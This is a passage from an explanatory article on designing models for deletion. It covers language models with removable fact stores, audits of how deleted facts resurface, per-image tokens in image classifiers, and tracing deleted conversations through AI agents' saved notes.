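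When the finished model writes, it produces a marker that opens a lookup, followed by an entity and a relation. The software compares this query with the stored entries and inserts the value of the most similar one. If no entry is similar enough, it inserts the word "unknown". The model then carries on writing.

Zhao and colleagues trained four models with lookups, ranging from 124 to 382 million weights, and an ordinary model of the same size for each. On new Wikipedia text, the models with lookups had a perplexity 1.98 lower on average. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. When the largest model with lookups wrote short biographies, 31.9% of its claims were correct, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Scores on general language tests were about the same with and without lookups.

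For the TOFU deletion test, Zhao and colleagues adapted a Llama model with a billion weights to use lookups and taught it about the 200 invented authors using the changed loss. They then deleted the database entries for ten authors. Forget quality was above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the model kept its other abilities, which NPO damaged. During training, the loss on the authors' details stayed high, while ordinary fine-tuning quickly lowered it. This is the most direct evidence that the details stayed out of the weights. But the test was easy, because GPT-4o had annotated all of TOFU and the researchers assumed that the database contained every fact about the authors.

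### Looking up without writing a query

Many facts do not fit the form of entity, relation and value. In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Cornell University, let the store hold any short stretch of text. (Yair Feldman, the first author, is not the Feldman who proved the theorem about memorisation.) Their model, Co-LMLM, produces a single marker instead of a query in words, and its last layer's activations at that marker serve as the query. The software returns the text whose key, another list of activations, is most similar to the query.

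The model has to learn to produce useful queries. For every fact in the training text, an annotator writes a question that the fact answers. The model reads the question too, which gives a second list of activations. If fᵢ is the query for fact i and qᵢ is the list from its question, the extra loss for that fact is

−ln [exp(fᵢ · qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ · qₖ / τ)]

averaged with the same expression with f and q swapped. The sum runs over all the questions in the batch, and τ is 0.07. Suppose a batch has two facts, and a query has a dot product of 0.9 with its own question and 0.6 with the other. The expression then comes to 0.014. If both dot products were equal, it would be 0.69. Feldman and colleagues add a quarter of this extra loss to the ordinary loss, which again skips the looked-up words. After training, they run the model over the text once more and store each fact's words under the activations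 at its marker.

Each entry also records its source document, so a developer could remove every entry that came from the woman's forum post and keep the one from the public register. The store would then have the same contents as if the post had never been used.

Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 and 360 million weights on Wikipedia. On articles from Simple English Wikipedia, lookups lowered perplexity from 14.4 to 11.8 for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 10.5 for the larger. These figures don't include the difficulty of predicting when to look something up, but the ranking was the same under a stricter calculation. They also trained a 360-million-weight version on 90 billion tokens of educational web text. Deleting ten TOFU authors from this model's store again gave a forget quality above 0.05 without harming its other abilities.

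### Retrieval added to an ordinary model

Many existing systems retrieve documents and place them in the prompt of an ordinary language model. *RETRO* and some other systems also use retrieval during the main training. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that this may move some knowledge out of the weights. But developers usually add retrieval to a model that has already memorised part of its training data. Deleting a document from the collection doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps whatever it learned from that document in training.

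Feldman and colleagues tried both approaches with models of 360 million weights trained on web text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Rare subjects (PopQA) | Hard short questions (SimpleQA) | Completing statements (T-REx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with retrieved passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
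| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with retrieved passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |
| Co-LMLM with its store off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |

Co-LMLM scores about the same as GPT-4o mini, a commercial OpenAI model, on the hard short questions. In a sample of 100 questions about rare subjects, Co-LMLM got 45 wrong, mostly because of lookup errors. In 32 of these cases the store returned the wrong text, and in 12 the model never looked up what the question asked for.

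The last row matters most for deletion. Feldman and colleagues take the large drop as evidence that the facts had moved from the weights to the store. But the drop is only relative to Co-LMLM with its store on. With the store off, Co-LMLM did almost as well as the ordinary model on rare subjects, and 16.2% of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 11.9% for the ordinary model. Ordinary models this small remember few rare facts, and a model can guess some answers from a name or from the wording of the question. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a particular fact is in the weights.

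### What survives a deletion

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested deletions one fact at a time. They used the 382-million-weight model that Zhao and colleagues released, its original database, and twelve small databases of their own about countries, politicians and sports. For each fact, they deleted the entry and any versions of it under other names. They then asked for the fact in up to six ways, each with lookup on and off, which gave 12,228 pairs of answers.

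With lookup off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time, or in about 13 cases. The weights probably hold more than this figure suggests. In Raeesi and Roed's example of this condition, the lookup returns "unknown", and a model trained to copy lookup results may repeat that word even if it could have produced the answer. When Zhao and colleagues switched the database off for the same model, it still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements correctly (some probably by guessing), compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model.

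With lookup on, the results depended on what else was in the database.

| Database | Correct before deletion (%) | Correct after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | about 46 | 0.7 |
| Each fact stored once | about 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts stored only under other names | about 33 | 6.2 |
| Similar entries with different answers added | about 46 | 7.2 |
| Other entries with the same answer added | about 33 | 13.6 |

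In the hardest database, the model still gave about two fifths as many correct answers after the deletions as before. For example, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the lookup returned another entry that named the city as the seat of the country's government, and the model gave the deleted answer.

Their settings probably raised these rates. When no entry was similar enough, their software returned the closest one instead of "unknown". The databases, with only 100 to 240 facts each, were also designed to make deletion difficult. Still, real collections contain many facts recorded in more than one way.

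Whether a rebuilt answer counts as a failure depends on the request. If the entry about the seat of government came from a document that nobody asked to delete, the answer meets the usual standard, as would an address that also appears in a public register. But meeting that standard does not help a woman who wants nobody to find her address, because the store might still hold her husband's address or an entry that says she lives above a certain bakery.

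Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting every entry whose similarity to the original exceeds a set threshold. This should catch reworded versions of the address, but it could remove other people's addresses and would probably miss the bakery's. They tested only answers that a small model could take from a single lookup. A more capable model could combine the entry about the woman with the entry about the bakery, so a developer would have to search for every set of entries from which the address can be inferred.

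### A token for each training picture

An image classifier has no words to leave out of the loss, so *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each training picture its own entry in a store. The system, MUNKEY, uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Each entry has a key, which a separate frozen network computes from the picture, and a learned token, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. The classifier predicts the label from the patches and the learned token together. The token is meant to hold whatever is peculiar to its picture.

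A new picture has no token of its own, so MUNKEY finds the stored keys most similar to the new picture's key and makes one prediction with each of their tokens. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to those from more similar keys. To delete a training picture, the developer deletes its key and token.

Training can go wrong in two ways. The network might read the label from the token and learn nothing from the patches, so it would classify new pictures poorly. Or it might ignore the token and memorise the picture in the shared weights, so deleting the token would not make it forget the picture. Laguna and colleagues therefore use dropout, which hides the patches in some randomly chosen training steps and the token in others. In some steps they also replace the picture's token with a mixture of its neighbours' tokens, to prepare the network for new pictures.

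They compared each unlearned network with a retrained one on its accuracy on new, retained and deleted pictures, and on the success of an attack that guesses whether a picture was in the training data. After they deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10, MUNKEY differed from a retrained MUNKEY by an average of 0.56 percentage points, while the best method for changing a finished network, gradient ascent combined with descent, differed from its own retrained model by 2.71. On photographs of skin diseases, the gap was 1.27 points for MUNKEY and 2.93 for the best alternative. When they deleted only 2% of the skin photographs, the two gaps were almost equal, at 1.57 and 1.61. MUNKEY's deletions took practically no time, while the other methods needed between 106 and 1,941 seconds on CIFAR-10.

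Laguna and colleagues say the design encourages separation but does not guarantee it. Every picture still changes the shared weights, and when dropout hides a picture's token, the model has to rely on those weights alone. With the tokens removed, the attack did no better than chance. But the attack uses only outputs, and information can remain in the weights without affecting them, as Korean did.

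A developer who needs exact deletion could use a nearest-neighbour classifier instead, provided the frozen network was never trained on the deleted pictures. This simpler method used the same keys and got 91.1% of new CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 92.6% for MUNKEY. The gap was much larger on skin diseases, where it got 74.6% right and MUNKEY got 81.1%.

### Notes that agents keep

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, often save notes between sessions, which can include records of conversations, summaries of those records, and conclusions the agent has drawn. If a user asks the agent to forget a conversation, deleting the record leaves its contents in the summary. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe another problem, which they call backflow. After a fact is deleted from the notes, the agent can reproduce it from its weights and save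 it as a new note. The agent can also retrieve a fact from an old note after the developer has removed that fact from the weights.

Their system records which notes each summary or conclusion came from. When a deletion request arrives, it first puts the conversation on a list that blocks retrieval. It then follows the links to everything derived from the conversation and deletes any note that has no other source. Keeping notes with other sources protects information from other conversations, but the links don't show which source contributed the woman's address. To be safe, the agent would have to rewrite the shared note from the remaining sources.

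The block list cannot stop the agent from saving the same fact again under a new identifier. Wang and colleagues therefore also train the model to respond to the deleted questions much as a network with random weights would. A limited memory model should need less of this training, because its weights would contain fewer facts for the agent to save again.

In a test on a medical agent with 8 billion weights and a memory of 2,000 entries based on exam questions, deleting only the requested entries, with the weights unchanged, left the agent with 88.3% accuracy on the deleted questions. Rebuilding the whole memory from the retained entries instead lowered this to 72.0%, which suggests that other notes had preserved much of the deleted information. The agent with the rebuilt memory still answered about 90% of new questions correctly, and it is unclear why it did so much worse on the deleted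 ones.

On another set of exam questions, the original agent got 89.3% of the forget set right. Its score fell to 85.7% when Wang and colleagues changed only the memory, 74.3% when they changed only the weights, and 73.0% when they changed both. After both changes, the agent got 92.5% of new questions right. An agent that had never stored the deleted questions would presumably score about the same on them as on new ones, so the full method seems to suppress these answers too strongly. Wang and colleagues also warn that their links may miss information that passes between agents that share a memory.

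### What a store cannot hold

Training can leave out only the facts that an annotator has found. In a check of passages from 25 Wikipedia articles, Co-LMLM's annotators missed 19 of 723 facts. At that rate, they would have missed about 6 million facts while building the Wikipedia store of 240 million entries, and ordinary training would write those into the weights. In some cases, the annotator's question gave away the answer or a fact from later in the article. Forum posts may be harder to annotate than encyclopedia articles, and a missed address would be as hard to remove as in any other model. The problem is smaller for a company whose facts are already in a database. *KARLA* (2026) describes a method for this case that generates training examples from the database.

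The store also grows with the data. Co-LMLM's store has 2.2 billion entries when the web text is included. Even heavily compressed to 96 bytes each, the keys take up about 211 gigabytes, some 300 times as much as the model's weights at two bytes per weight. At the same number of entries per token, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would produce about 330 billion entries, with 31 terabytes of keys.

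Unlike the weights, the store holds everything the annotator found, including people's addresses, in readable form, so anyone who obtains a copy can search it. But a developer could release the weights and keep the store on her own servers. Deleting an entry would then also work for people who had already downloaded the model, as long as they had not copied the entry and the weights did not also contain it.

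Style and skills do not fit into entries. A novelist's style is spread over nearly every sentence of her books, and the reasoning a model learns from a collection of proofs is spread just as widely over the proofs. Leaving all those words out of the loss would mean not training on the texts. The model can also memorise the wording around the facts, because that wording stays in the loss. If a novelist wants the model to gain nothing from her work, the model would therefore have to be retrained without it, unless a removable module had confined the work's influence from the start.
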